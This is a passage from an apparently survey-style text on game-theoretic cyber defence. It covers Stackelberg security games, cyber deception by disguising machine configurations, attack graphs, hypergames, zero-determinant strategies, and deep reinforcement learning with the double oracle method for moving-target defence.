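Stackelberg models became standard in physical security before they spread to networks. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two early systems built on them. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights. In both, the defender allocates limited resources to targets, and the attacker picks a target after watching the defender.

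One argument for the model is that commitment never hurts the defender, at least when the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, because the defender could always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy. Another is that the attacker has less to work out. It needs only the plan it has observed and its own payoffs to respond, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it has to infer the defender's strategy from the defender's payoffs, which it is unlikely to know.

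The most common justification for assuming that the attacker knows the defender's plan is that such an attacker is the worst case. This is correct in a zero-sum game, because an attacker who knows less can at best make the same choice as a perfectly informed one. A defender who has minimised its loss to the perfectly informed attacker therefore can't lose more to one who knows less.

In other games the argument can fail. The fast schedule in FlipIt works only if the attacker knows about it. An attacker who hasn't noticed it keeps attacking, which leaves both sides worse off. The server-control game isn't zero-sum either, so a strategy computed against a fully informed attacker doesn't necessarily limit the damage from an uninformed one.

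Critics also object that real attackers seldom see the defender's plan. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) points out that many attackers do little surveillance, and that some defences, such as plainclothes police, are hard to observe. In *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022), assuming that the attacker knows everything leads to a very aggressive defence, while a more realistic assumption may give users more uptime.

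Korzhyk and colleagues reply that the defender often doesn't have to choose between planning for an attacker who has been watching and planning for one who hasn't. They prove that if any resource able to cover a group of targets can also cover just part of the group, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so the same plan is right in both cases. When this condition failed, exceptions were still extremely rare in their experiments. However, the result fails in a relatively large number of games when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as attackers on a network often do.

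Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, offer a different reply. Their attacker has seen k of the defender's draws and takes the observed frequencies to be the plan. A "lazy" defender optimises against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the plan, while a better-informed defender knows k and optimises for exactly that. In a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, their proof shows that the better-informed defender gains at most

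2√(ln(mdk + 1) / k) + 2 / (mdk + 1)

over the lazy one, where m is the number of resources and d is the most targets that one resource can cover. The total number of targets doesn't matter.

With one resource that covers one target, this limit is 0.06 after 10,000 observations and 0.26 after a year of daily ones. After ten observations it is 1.16, more than half the range of payoffs, so the theorem guarantees little against attackers who act after only a few observations. The lazy plan still never does worse than its worst-case value, and the defender only misses a chance to exploit the attacker's ignorance. Blum and colleagues also give an example of a game that isn't zero-sum in which the lazy defender falls short by nearly 1/2 even when k is large.

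### The Cyber Deception Game

Schlenker and colleagues study how the attacker's knowledge affects obfuscation in a model they call the Cyber Deception Game. Each machine has a true configuration, which determines its value to the attacker, and a displayed configuration, which is what a scan shows. That value can be negative if the machine is so well secured that attacking it wastes effort, or if it holds fake data.

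The defender decides how many machines of each true configuration get each display. Some displays can't be used for some configurations, and the total cost of the disguises must stay within a budget. Ye and colleagues keep this distinction between true and displayed configurations, and use differential privacy to choose the displays.

Machines with the same display look identical to the attacker, so it picks a display and attacks one of the machines behind it at random. If n(f, g) machines of true configuration f show display g, and U(f) is what such a machine is worth, the expected gain from attacking display g is

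Σ n(f, g) U(f) / Σ n(f, g),

with both sums over all true configurations f. This is just the average worth of the machines behind the display. The game is zero-sum.

A rational attacker, which Schlenker and colleagues call "powerful", knows the assignment and attacks the display with the highest average. A naive attacker has a fixed ranking of displays, perhaps based on a public vulnerability database, and attacks the highest-ranked display it finds. The defender knows this ranking.

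No assignment of displays can keep a rational attacker's expected gain below the average worth of all the machines, because displays divide the machines into groups and at least one group must have an average at or above the overall one. Making every machine look alike holds the attacker to exactly the overall average, so it is optimal whenever it is feasible and affordable, but often it isn't. Schlenker and colleagues' example of a server worth 10 that looks the same as one worth nothing also has a third machine, worth 6. One display can cover only the machines worth 10 and 0, and another only those worth 0 and 6. The defender's best option is to pair the 10 with the 0, so a rational attacker targets the third machine and gains 6, more than the overall average of 5.33.

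Suppose the office has a database server worth 10, an application server worth 4 and a print server worth 1, and can give any of them any display without penalty. A naive attacker always attacks whatever looks like a database.

| What the scan shows | Naive attacker gains | Attacker who knows the scheme gains |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10 | 10 |
| Database and print server with labels swapped | 1 | 10 |
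| Print server as a database, the other two sharing another label | 1 | 7 |
| All three alike | 5 | 5 |

Swapping the labels works perfectly against the naive attacker, but it is no better than honest labels against an attacker who knows the scheme, who will attack the "print server". The third scheme does at least as well as the swap against both attackers, because each of the two valuable machines helps hide the other. Making all three machines look alike does 4 worse against the naive attacker but comes with a guarantee against any attacker.

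If the defender assigns probability q to the attacker knowing the scheme, the third scheme's expected loss is 1 + 6q, which is below 5 when q is less than 2/3. So a defender who is fairly confident that its scheme is secret has good reason not to plan for the worst case. Schlenker and colleagues leave attackers between their two extremes to future work.

The rational attacker in the Cyber Deception Game knows more than the usual Stackelberg follower. If the office assigned the three labels at random, an attacker who knew this but not the outcome would expect 5 from every label, just as if the machines looked alike. The game assumes instead that the defender can't randomise and that the rational attacker knows the actual assignment. It also ends after one attack, so the attacker can't use what a break-in reveals.

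### Computing the best disguise

Finding the best assignment against a rational attacker is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for many well-known problems that have none so far. The proof uses the NP-hard problem of splitting a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes the worth of a machine, and the numbers add up to 2r. The proof then adds two machines worth −r each, one that can only show the first of two displays and one that can only show the second. The average worth is now zero, and the defender can keep the attacker's expected gain at zero only by dividing the original numbers into two groups that each sum to r. Finding the best assignment therefore reveals whether an equal split exists.

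Against a naive attacker, the problem is easy without a budget limit. The defender considers each display as the one the attacker will choose, which requires that no machine shows a display the attacker likes better. Machines that can't avoid the chosen display must show it. The defender adds other machines, starting with the least valuable, as long as they lower the average worth of the machines showing that display. It then picks the display with the lowest average. With a budget limit, this problem becomes NP-hard too, because moving valuable machines away from the attacked display under a spending limit is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit.

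For the rational attacker, Schlenker and colleagues give an exact method and a fast approximate one. The exact method is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The approximate method, Greedy-Minimax, puts the machines in random order and gives each in turn the display, within the budget, that keeps the value of the attacker's best option as low as possible at that point. It repeats this with many orders and keeps the best result. With a single unlucky order, the loss can exceed the optimum by a factor proportional to the number of machines.

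They tested both methods on randomly generated games, and the greedy method tried 1,000 orders per game. With 15 machines and 10 to 20 displays, the greedy method always finished in under a second, and the attacker gained at most 3.4% more than under the exact solution. It found an optimal assignment in 142 of 150 games with 10 machines and in 96 of 150 games with 20 machines.

In the same experiments, assignments designed for a naive attacker did significantly worse against a rational one than the exact solution, except in the smallest networks, which had five machines. Assignments designed for a rational attacker also did much worse against a naive one than assignments that exploited its fixed ranking. A defender that overestimates the attacker misses a chance to reduce its loss further, but the loss stays within the limit it calculated. That limit no longer holds if the defender underestimates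 the attacker.

That comparison assumes a zero-sum game. *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information* (Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. An attacker after money and a defender protecting state secrets may value the same machines differently, so making all machines look alike is not always best. Suppose the attacker values two machines at 10 and 1, while the defender would lose 1 and 10. If the machines are labelled truthfully, the attacker takes the first and the defender loses 1, compared with an average of 5.5 if the machines look alike.

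Thakoor and colleagues keep the fully informed attacker, because insiders may leak the scheme, but assume that it breaks ties against the defender, which gives a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. The usual assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour depends on the defender being able to adjust its probabilities slightly, which is impossible if it can't randomise.

### Three attackers on the same networks

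*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, by Kouam and Rass, uses three attack graphs to test how much the attacker's knowledge matters. An attack graph maps the steps an intruder could take from one foothold to the next. Two of the graphs describe industrial robots, and the third describes Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application.

The defender chooses a fixed number of points to protect, and the sensors there catch every attacker who passes through. The defender also visits at random times, and the attacker moves only between visits. At the chosen rates, the attacker completes each step before the next visit with probability 2/3, so an unprotected two-step route succeeds 44% of the time and a five-step route 13%.

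The fully informed attacker sees which points are protected. The blind attacker treats every point as equally likely to be protected. The partly informed attacker holds a belief about each point, and the defender knows the distribution these beliefs come from, perhaps because the defender planted them through deliberate leaks.

On the graph of the MiR100, a mobile warehouse robot, the attacker's knowledge made no difference. The graph has 16 points and few alternative routes, many of which pass through the same point, so an attacker with better information had no better route to choose. The best defence was the same against all three attackers and performed equally well against each. With five protected points, the attacker succeeded with probability 0.025, compared with 0.167 when the defender guarded the shortest routes.

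Unguard has 33 points and four largely separate lines of attack, so no single point blocks them all. Here the best defence did depend on what the attacker knew. Against a partly informed attacker, a placement designed for that attacker's beliefs did better than one designed for a fully informed attacker. With optimised placements, the attacker's chance of success fell from about 0.375 with one protected point to 0.09 with five. Guarding the shortest routes left it at 0.275. This threefold difference reflects the benefit of optimising the placement rather than of limiting what the attacker knows.

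Kouam and Rass also prove that a defender who plans for the correct distribution of beliefs never does worse on average than one who uses the Stackelberg placement. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the first defender minimises that average. The result does not apply to a defender who plans for the wrong distribution.

Like Schlenker and colleagues, they don't let the defender randomise, which makes the informed attacker especially strong. In a network with two separate two-step routes and a single sensor, an attacker who sees the sensor takes the other route and succeeds 44% of the time. If the defender places the sensor by coin toss, and the attacker knows this but not the result, the chance falls to 22%. Part of the disadvantage of facing an informed attacker on a graph like Unguard may therefore come from the fixed placement.

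### Players who misunderstand the game

In the models described so far, even a poorly informed attacker knows the rules and what each target is worth. A hypergame drops this assumption. Each player has its own understanding of the game and may not realise that the other's is different. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker that misperceives the payoffs. The attacker sees one of several possible versions of them, drawn from a known distribution, and believes that the defender faces the same uncertainty. The defender knows both the true payoffs and the distribution of the attacker's errors.

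The defender may reveal this advantage by exploiting it. If the defender's behaviour makes no sense in the game the attacker thinks it is playing, the attacker may realise that its view of the game is wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response and also matches what the other expects, so neither has a reason to change its strategy or its view of the game.

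Their main theorem shows that a Stackelberg solution has this property if a certain system of linear equations has a solution with non-negative strategies. In random games with five to ten targets and five to ten versions of the payoffs, this test gave no false positives and recognised at least 75% of the Stackelberg solutions that had the property. A second theorem shows that the defender can be slightly wrong about the distribution of the attacker's errors without having to change its strategy.

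These stability results account only for what the players infer from each other's strategies, but attackers also learn from what their attacks yield. An attacker that expected customer records and found a print queue can tell that something is wrong without analysing the defender's behaviour. The equilibrium is therefore most plausible when attacks are rare or their outcomes are hard to interpret.

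### Zero-determinant strategies

A defender can also try to choose a strategy whose effect depends less on what the attacker knows. The office's mix of one-third Linux does this in a small way, because it fixes the attacker's average gain at 2 whichever exploit the attacker prepares. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a repeated game with K targets. At each step, the defender protects one target and the attacker attacks one, and both can base their choice on the previous step.

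A zero-determinant strategy, first described for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012, forces the long-run average payoffs of the two players onto a straight line:

α × (defender's average) + β × (attacker's average) + γ = 0.

The defender chooses α, β and γ within certain limits, and the equation holds whatever the attacker does.

Let pₖ be the probability that the defender protects target k next, and let xₖ be 1 if it protected k in the previous step and 0 otherwise. Over a long game, both average to the fraction of steps in which the defender protects k, so pₖ − xₖ averages zero. The defender picks its probabilities so that, after every outcome, a weighted sum of these differences equals α times its own payoff in the previous step, plus β times the attacker's, plus γ. Since the weighted sum averages zero over a long game, so does this combination of payoffs.

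Such a strategy can match the Stackelberg solution under some conditions but cannot beat it, because the Stackelberg solution is by definition the best commitment against an attacker who responds optimally. When the strategy does match it, the line either slopes upward, so that an attacker pursuing its own gain also raises the defender's payoff, or fixes one player's average payoff.

The main attraction of Cheng and colleagues' zero-determinant strategy is speed. Computing it takes a number of operations proportional to K³, while their worst-case bound for computing the exact Stackelberg solution grows like 2 to the power of K³. In simulations of a network of connected devices, the zero-determinant strategy came close to the Stackelberg payoff in every setting and equalled it in some. In a second simulation, a crowdsourcing platform faced a worker who alternated between honest and malicious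 behaviour. The zero-determinant strategy gave the platform a higher average payoff than the Stackelberg strategy when the worker started out malicious, and a steadier one when the worker started out honest.

These strategies exist only under demanding conditions, though. Each target has a pair of payoffs, one for each player, that applies if the target is attacked while undefended. For all but two of the targets, these pairs must lie on a single straight line. They usually don't when there are five or more targets whose values are unrelated.

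The defender also has to see which target the attacker chose in the previous step, because the defender's next probabilities depend on that choice. In the server-control game, the defender may miss a probe and never learns whether one succeeded. A strategy that works whatever the attacker knows can therefore still fail if the defender lacks the information it needs.

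## How does deep reinforcement learning find a strategy when the opponent adapts too?

No formula gives the best policy for the server-control game, in which the attacker probes ten servers and the defender reimages them. But a program can learn a good policy by playing many times. Eghtesad and colleagues use deep Q-learning, which is designed for a single learner in an environment whose rules don't change. An opponent who is also learning violates that assumption, so they combine deep Q-learning with the double oracle method, which keeps one player's strategy fixed while the other learns.

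### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates Q(o, a) for every observation o and action a. This is the total discounted payoff a player can expect if it takes action a after observing o and acts as well as possible afterwards. Once the estimates are accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest value for the current observation.

The program starts with arbitrary estimates. At each step it observes o, takes action a, receives a payoff r and then observes o′. It uses these to update one estimate:

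Q(o, a) ← (1 − η) Q(o, a) + η [r + γ max Q(o′, a′)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available at the next step, γ is the discount factor, and the learning rate η determines how far the estimate moves. The target, in square brackets, is the payoff just received plus the program's current estimate of the payoffs that follow.

Suppose the defender controls all ten servers and estimates the value of reimaging one of them at 80. It reimages the server, receives a reward of 0.97 for the nine that remain online, and estimates the value of its best next action at 90. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.97 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.07. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 80 to about 81.

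The program also has to try actions that currently look bad, or it would never correct an estimate that is too low. Eghtesad and colleagues' learner starts by choosing every action at random, then gradually reduces the share of random actions to 2%.

A table of all the estimates would be far too large. Even if each server could appear to the defender in only ten different ways, ten servers would give ten billion observations. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs an estimate for each action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

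[r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]²

over a batch of past steps. Eghtesad and colleagues keep the last 5,000 steps and draw 32 of them at random for each update, because consecutive steps are too similar to learn from in order. Their network has two hidden layers of 32 units each. An update for one observation also changes the estimates for similar ones, so the program doesn't have to visit every observation.

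Q-learning works best when the current observation contains everything relevant to the future, but here it doesn't. The defender's input therefore also includes the time since each server's last observed probe and last reimage. This brings the input to 50 numbers, compared with about 30,000 for a full record near the end of a game. It still leaves out the timing of earlier probes, which might have helped the defender recognise the attacker's policy.

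A discount factor as high as 0.99 makes the estimates harder to learn, but the players need it because the benefits of their actions come late. In the example above, only 0.97 of the target comes from the game, while 89.1 comes from the program's own estimate, so an error at one step carries over almost in full to the step before. The differences that matter are also tiny, as when reimaging a healthy server lowers the defender's total of about 98 by only about 0.08.

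### Two learners at once

Suppose both players learn in this way, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. In the office example, a break-in is worth 6 on Linux and 3 on Windows. If the defender runs Linux, the attacker soon learns to prepare the Linux exploit. The defender then learns to run Windows, the attacker learns the Windows exploit, and the defender goes back to Linux. They keep switching because each player's estimates describe how the opponent used to play.

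A Q-learner always takes the action with the highest value, so it can't play the equilibrium here, which requires randomness. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that a policy without randomness is as exploitable as possible in rock-paper-scissors. Even when learners can randomise, their policies generally cycle, diverge or change chaotically if they simply train against each other.

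Even if training stabilizes, each player may have learned to play well only with the opponent it trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in laser tag, a simulated game in which two players with a limited view score points by hitting each other with light beams. They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random numbers, and then paired players from different runs. The players' combined score was 34% lower than with their training partners on the smallest map, and 72% lower on one of the larger maps. In an apple-collecting game, where neither player has to react much to the other, it was only 0.3% lower. Because the measure combines both players' points, it doesn't show whose score fell.

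A defender can overfit to scripted attackers as well. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the top defenders from a public contest, CAGE Challenge 2, are very good at the contest's task but brittle outside it. *PoolFlip* shows that the order of training matters. Its version of FlipIt lasts 100 steps, and a player earns one point for each step in control and loses points for its actions. A defender that trained against five scripted attackers one after another averaged 23.2 points against them. A second defender, which trained against a changing mixture of all five, weighted towards the attackers that were hardest for it, averaged 31.1. Against variants that neither had trained against, the first averaged about 14 and the second about 32.

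### The double oracle method

The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids the moving opponent by alternating between two tasks. It solves a small game exactly and then looks for strategies outside that game that would do better:

1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players can use only these strategies.
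3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, searching all possible strategies.
4. If neither best response earns more than the player's current mixture, stop. Otherwise, add the new strategies and return to step 2.

In the office example, the method might start with a defender who can only run Linux and an attacker who can only prepare the Linux exploit.

| Round | Defender can run | Attacker can prepare | Solution of the small game | Better response found |
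|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linux | Linux exploit | Attacker gains 6 | Run Windows |
| 2 | Linux, Windows | Linux exploit | Defender runs Windows, attacker gains 0 | Prepare the Windows exploit |
| 3 | Linux, Windows | Linux exploit, Windows exploit | Both choose Linux with probability 1/3, attacker gains 2 | None |

The method keeps the old strategies and solves for a mixture of all of them, so the defender's switch to Windows in round 2 doesn't start a cycle.

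In this example the method ends up with every strategy in the game, so it saves no work. Lanctot and colleagues note that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors. The method saves work when many strategies are poor. If the office also had an unpatched system that either exploit could break into for a gain of 6, running that system would never be a best response, so the method would never add it.

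If each player has a finite number of strategies, the method must eventually stop at an equilibrium of the full game. But this can take many rounds, and each round requires finding a best response among all possible strategies. Computing that response exactly is infeasible in the server-control game.

Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact best response with one that a neural network learns. At the start of each training game, the program draws one of the opponent's policies from the fixed mixture, and the opponent follows it until the game ends. The learner therefore faces an environment with fixed rules and can use any ordinary reinforcement learning method. When players from different training runs were paired in laser tag, a parallel version of this approach cut the resulting loss to between 5.5% and 15%.

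In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) used the combination to decide which intrusion alerts to investigate first. A year later, Eghtesad and colleagues applied it to moving-target defence.

### Training both sides of the server-control game

Eghtesad and colleagues start with hand-written policies from Prakash and Wellman. The attacker has four: do nothing, probe a random server that it doesn't control, probe whichever of those servers it has already probed most, or probe that most-probed server only while it controls less than half the network. The defender's five policies include doing nothing, reimaging a random server every four steps, and reimaging the most-probed server every four steps. The defender can also estimate how many servers it still controls and reimage the most suspicious one when the estimate falls below 80%.

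The defender's fifth policy, Probe-Count-or-Period, reimages a server that has received more than seven probes or has not been probed for a certain time. Against an attacker who does nothing, the policy earns 98.20, the same score as never reimaging, so the second condition must apply only to servers that the attacker has probed before.

The program solves the game between these nine policies, then trains a deep Q-network for the attacker against the defender's equilibrium mixture. It adds the new policy, solves the enlarged game, and trains a network for the defender against the attacker's new mixture. It repeats these steps until neither side's new policy does better than its current mixture.

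Each training run consisted of 500 games of 1,000 steps and took about 1.5 hours on a single processor core. The payoffs settled after about four runs per side. Eghtesad and colleagues give the total training time as six hours, but that covers only four runs. Eight runs in sequence, four for each side, would take about twelve hours. After training, choosing an action takes milliseconds.

The program also has to estimate how each new policy does against every policy on the other side. After four additions to each side, there are nine defender policies and eight attacker policies, which make 72 pairs. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, identify this step as the bottleneck in detailed simulators, because every pair needs many simulated games and the number of pairs is the product of the two policy counts. Solving the small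 game takes only milliseconds. Training also gets harder if a player can act on any group of machines at once, as in the simulator *CyGym* (2025). Ten servers then allow 1,024 actions at each step, compared with 11 here.

When the responses are learned, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an equilibrium. The method stops if training fails to find a better policy, even though one may exist. Training a neural network of this size on 500 games may not have been enough to find it.

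The original method also relies on the game being zero-sum, which guarantees that every equilibrium has the same payoffs. The server-control game isn't zero-sum, so it could have several equilibria with quite different payoffs. Similarly, two people who want to meet could settle on either of two cafés, even if both prefer the same one. The equilibrium the method reaches can depend on the starting policies and on what the neural networks happen to learn. Such games are also hard to solve exactly, so Eghtesad and colleagues use an approximate solver even for the small game.

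### What the trained players achieve

In the baseline game, the attacker wants disruption and the defender wants availability. Eghtesad and colleagues ran this game three times starting from the hand-written policies and three times starting from players who do nothing, to see how much the starting point matters.

| Starting policies | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 46.46, 49.13, 46.58 | 88.69, 87.27, 88.60 |
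| Doing nothing | 50.72, 46.34, 47.68 | 90.23, 89.83, 88.92 |

Eghtesad and colleagues conclude that the choice of equilibrium isn't a significant problem in practice. The defender's payoffs support this because they are close together, but the attacker's vary more than they seem to. The attacker gets 26.89 for doing nothing, and attacking adds between 19 and 24 to that, so the largest gain is over a fifth higher than the smallest. All six runs also used the same kind of network, so they could all have missed the same better policy.

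Lowering the deduction for each probe raises the attacker's score considerably but barely lowers the defender's. In two runs with a deduction of 0.10 instead of 0.20, the attacker scored about 58 and the defender about 87. With a deduction of 0.05, the attacker scored about 63 and the defender again about 87.

Most of the attacker's improvement seems to come from losing fewer points for the same attack. An attacker who probes at every step loses about 20 points over the whole game at the baseline rate, 10 at the middle rate and 5 at the lowest. Adding these points back to the attacker's scores gives 66 to 71 at the baseline rate and 68 at each of the other two. The results therefore fit an attacker who probes almost constantly at all three rates and does about equally well before these losses.

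The deduction matters more if the attacker wants only control and gains nothing from servers being offline. With such an attacker and the baseline rate, both players receive exactly what they would if neither acted. When the deduction falls to 0.10, attacking becomes worthwhile and the attacker's score rises from 26.89 to 30.87. An attacker who also benefits from downtime gains about 20 from attacking even at the baseline rate, so much of the gain from attacking comes from the downtime that the defender causes by reimaging.

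### How close a simple rule comes

Against the hand-written attacker who probes random servers, the learned defender scores 88.16, while a defender who never reimages scores 46.74. But in Eghtesad and colleagues' comparison, a defender using Probe-Count-or-Period also achieves most of that improvement.

| Attacker | Defender's payoff with Probe-Count-or-Period | Defender's payoff with the learned mixture |
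|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 98.20 | 97.47 |
| Probes the most-probed server | 93.01 | 87.84 |
| Probes a random server | 89.48 | 88.16 |
| Stops at half the network | 88.81 | 87.91 |
| Learned mixture | 91.32 | 92.38 |

The simple rule scores higher than the learned defender against all four hand-written attackers and only 1.06 lower against the learned attacker. Its lowest score in the table is also slightly higher than the learned defender's lowest. The learned defender reimages servers even when nobody is attacking, which raises an idle attacker's payoff from 26.89 to 33.23.

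The one result that favours the learned defender is doubtful. The 92.38 should be the defender's equilibrium payoff, but the six repeats gave only 87 to 90. If the true value were in that range, the defender could do better by switching to Probe-Count-or-Period, which can't happen in an equilibrium of a game that includes that rule as a strategy. The numbers may come from different runs, but a gap of 1.06 is too small to show that learning helped.

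An equilibrium strategy is meant to hold up against an attacker trained to beat it. The comparison doesn't test whether the simple rule, Probe-Count-or-Period, does too, because the learned attacker trained against mixtures of defenders. An attacker trained against the simple rule alone might learn, for example, to probe each server seven times and move on before triggering a reimage. If it did much more damage to the simple rule than a specially trained attacker did to the learned mixture, that would be an argument for the learned defender.

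In the baseline, the defender also sees every probe, so its count of probes since the last reimage is always correct and it only has to guess whether one of them succeeded. This helps both defenders. A fixed threshold of seven would be harder to apply on a real network, where probes can look like ordinary traffic. A learned policy might cope better with unreliable counts, but the baseline doesn't test this.

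### Alternatives to the double oracle method

Side-by-side learning fails in its simplest form, but some versions of it may work better than the double oracle method. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods in about 7,000 training runs on five zero-sum games. The games were liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Three of the methods were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions to raise the expected payoff. They also reward randomness and limit how much a policy can change in one update, which helps prevent the cycles described above.

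These three methods, each playing against itself, produced the policies that were hardest for a worst-case opponent to exploit. The double oracle method with learned responses was mostly uncompetitive. It did poorly in three of the games, and in one of the Hex games it found an equilibrium in only some runs.

Rudolph and colleagues caution against generalising too far. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only the original version of the learned double oracle method, and some methods might have caught up with longer training. All five games are also zero-sum. Still, the results give less reason to assume that a cyber-defence game needs the double oracle method, and Eghtesad and colleagues didn't compare their program with a well-tuned policy-gradient learner.

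Another approach builds the equilibrium into Q-learning itself. Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, train a network to estimate the value of every pair of actions, one for each player. For any situation, the network outputs a payoff table like the one for Linux and Windows, which the program can solve for a mixed equilibrium. A separate policy network for each player learns to imitate that player's half of the solution. The payoff tables keep changing during training, so the equilibria can change abruptly. To keep the value estimates stable, Xie and colleagues calculate the targets from the players' current policies instead of from the equilibria.

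The network that produces the tables takes both players' observations as input, but each player's policy takes only that player's own. In the server-control game, the network's input would show which servers the attacker controls, so the solved table could recommend reimaging exactly those. A defender without that information can only imitate the average of the better-informed solutions' recommendations, which isn't necessarily a good policy when it has to guess. Xie and colleagues report that their defender steadily improved against B-line, a scripted attacker in the simulator CybORG. This shows that the defender learned, but results against one scripted attacker can't establish that it reached an equilibrium.

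### Proving the shape of the policy first

A general neural network has to learn everything about a good policy from experience. The program has much less to learn if the form of the best policy can be worked out mathematically. Datar and Dujardin (2025) take this approach in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, using a smaller version of the server-control game.

The game has one system, which either the defender or the attacker controls. At each step, the defender reimages it or waits, and the attacker probes it or waits. Whoever controls the system receives a reward of 1 per step, and each player's actions reduce its own reward. Reimaging takes effect at once, without taking the system offline. The attacker knows who controls the system. The defender notices each probe with some probability and maintains a belief b, the probability that the attacker is in control.

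Datar and Dujardin prove that against any fixed attacker policy, the defender's best response is to reimage when b is above a threshold and otherwise wait. In a single step, reimaging gives the defender 1 − C whoever was in control, where C is the penalty for reimaging, while waiting gives it 1 − b on average. A defender who cared only about the current step would therefore use C as the threshold. One who looks further ahead has reason to reimage at a lower b, because reimaging also improves its position in later steps.

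The attacker's best response is also a threshold strategy. The attacker has no reason to probe a system it already controls, and otherwise it stops probing once the defender's belief is high enough that a reimage is likely.

Each player's policy then comes down to one unknown number. Datar and Dujardin replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that the probability of reimaging is

1 / (1 + exp(−K(b − θ))),

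where θ is the threshold and K determines how steep the curve is. The program plays many games, estimates whether a slightly higher or lower θ would raise the player's payoff, and moves θ in that direction. It does this for the attacker with the defender's policy fixed, then the other way round, and repeats. By comparison, a network of the size that Eghtesad and colleagues use has about 3,000 adjustable numbers.

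Datar and Dujardin computed the thresholds for reimaging costs between 0.1 and 1 and for three probing costs. At a probing cost of 0.01, the defender's threshold rose with the reimaging cost, while the attacker's stayed the same. At a probing cost of 0.05, both thresholds rose with the reimaging cost. When the reimaging cost was very low, however, the attacker's threshold was zero, so it never probed, because the defender could remove it too quickly for an attack to be worthwhile. At a probing cost of 0.1, the attacker refrained from probing over a wider range of reimaging costs.

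These results depend on simplifications that remove much of what makes moving-target defence different. Datar and Dujardin start from the same formula as Eghtesad and colleagues, in which each failed probe makes the next more likely to succeed, but they then treat probing as memoryless and give every probe the same chance of success. With the value of α from the server-control game, a probe that follows ten failures would have a 4.9% chance of success instead of 42%. A reimage therefore only removes an attacker who is already in control, and can't make the attacker's knowledge out of date because the attacker doesn't accumulate any.

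The model also makes the attacker unusually well informed. The attacker's policy depends on the defender's belief, which the attacker could work out only if it knew which of its probes the defender had noticed. The defender, however, seems to overlook evidence, because the formula for updating its belief treats a probe as equally likely whoever is in control, although the attacker has no reason to probe a system it already holds. If the defender is 60% sure that the attacker is in control and then sees a probe, the formula raises its belief to 62%. If the defender took into account that an attacker in control doesn't probe, its belief would drop to 4.9%, the chance that this latest probe succeeded.

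There is also no proof that the alternating updates converge. Datar and Dujardin call their procedure fictitious play, but each player responds only to the opponent's latest policy, rather than to the average of its past policies as in fictitious play. This is how the cycle between Linux and Windows arose. They don't compare the method with others. It would also be harder to apply to ten servers, because the defender would have ten beliefs but could reimage only one server at a time, so a single threshold would no longer describe its policy.

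Earlier work on a related game provides better evidence for the general idea. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models the attacker's and defender's decisions as choices of when to act, and proves that the best strategies have thresholds. Its learning method uses this structure and converged faster than a leading form of fictitious play that doesn't use it. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) proves that a game of this kind has an equilibrium, and that the best responses have thresholds under conditions it describes as generally met in practice.

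## How does a defender learn without knowing which attacker it faces?

The defenders in the previous section trained in games where the researchers had fixed the attacker's goals and abilities. A real defender usually knows less. It may know which types of attacker exist but not which one it faces, or it may face an attacker that matches none of those types. Attackers may also gain abilities that didn't exist when the defender trained.

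### Several known types of attacker

Suppose half the attackers interested in the office's web server have exploits for both Linux and Windows, while the other half have only a Linux exploit. A break-in is again worth 6 on Linux and 3 on Windows. If the office runs Linux with probability 1/3, it loses 2 a day on average to either type. If it always runs Windows, it loses 3 to attackers with both exploits and nothing to the others, which averages 1.5. Knowing the proportions therefore helps the office reduce its losses, but if it relies on them and every attacker turns out to have both exploits, it loses 3 a day instead of 2.

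This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy and each type of attacker responds to it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) extends it to many steps. In its model of a web application, the state is the running configuration. At each step, the defender chooses the next configuration, and the attacker's type comes from a probability distribution that the defender knows. Every type knows the defender's policy but not which configuration the defender will randomly draw next. Because the policy can depend on the current configuration, the defender can account for some switches using more resources than others.

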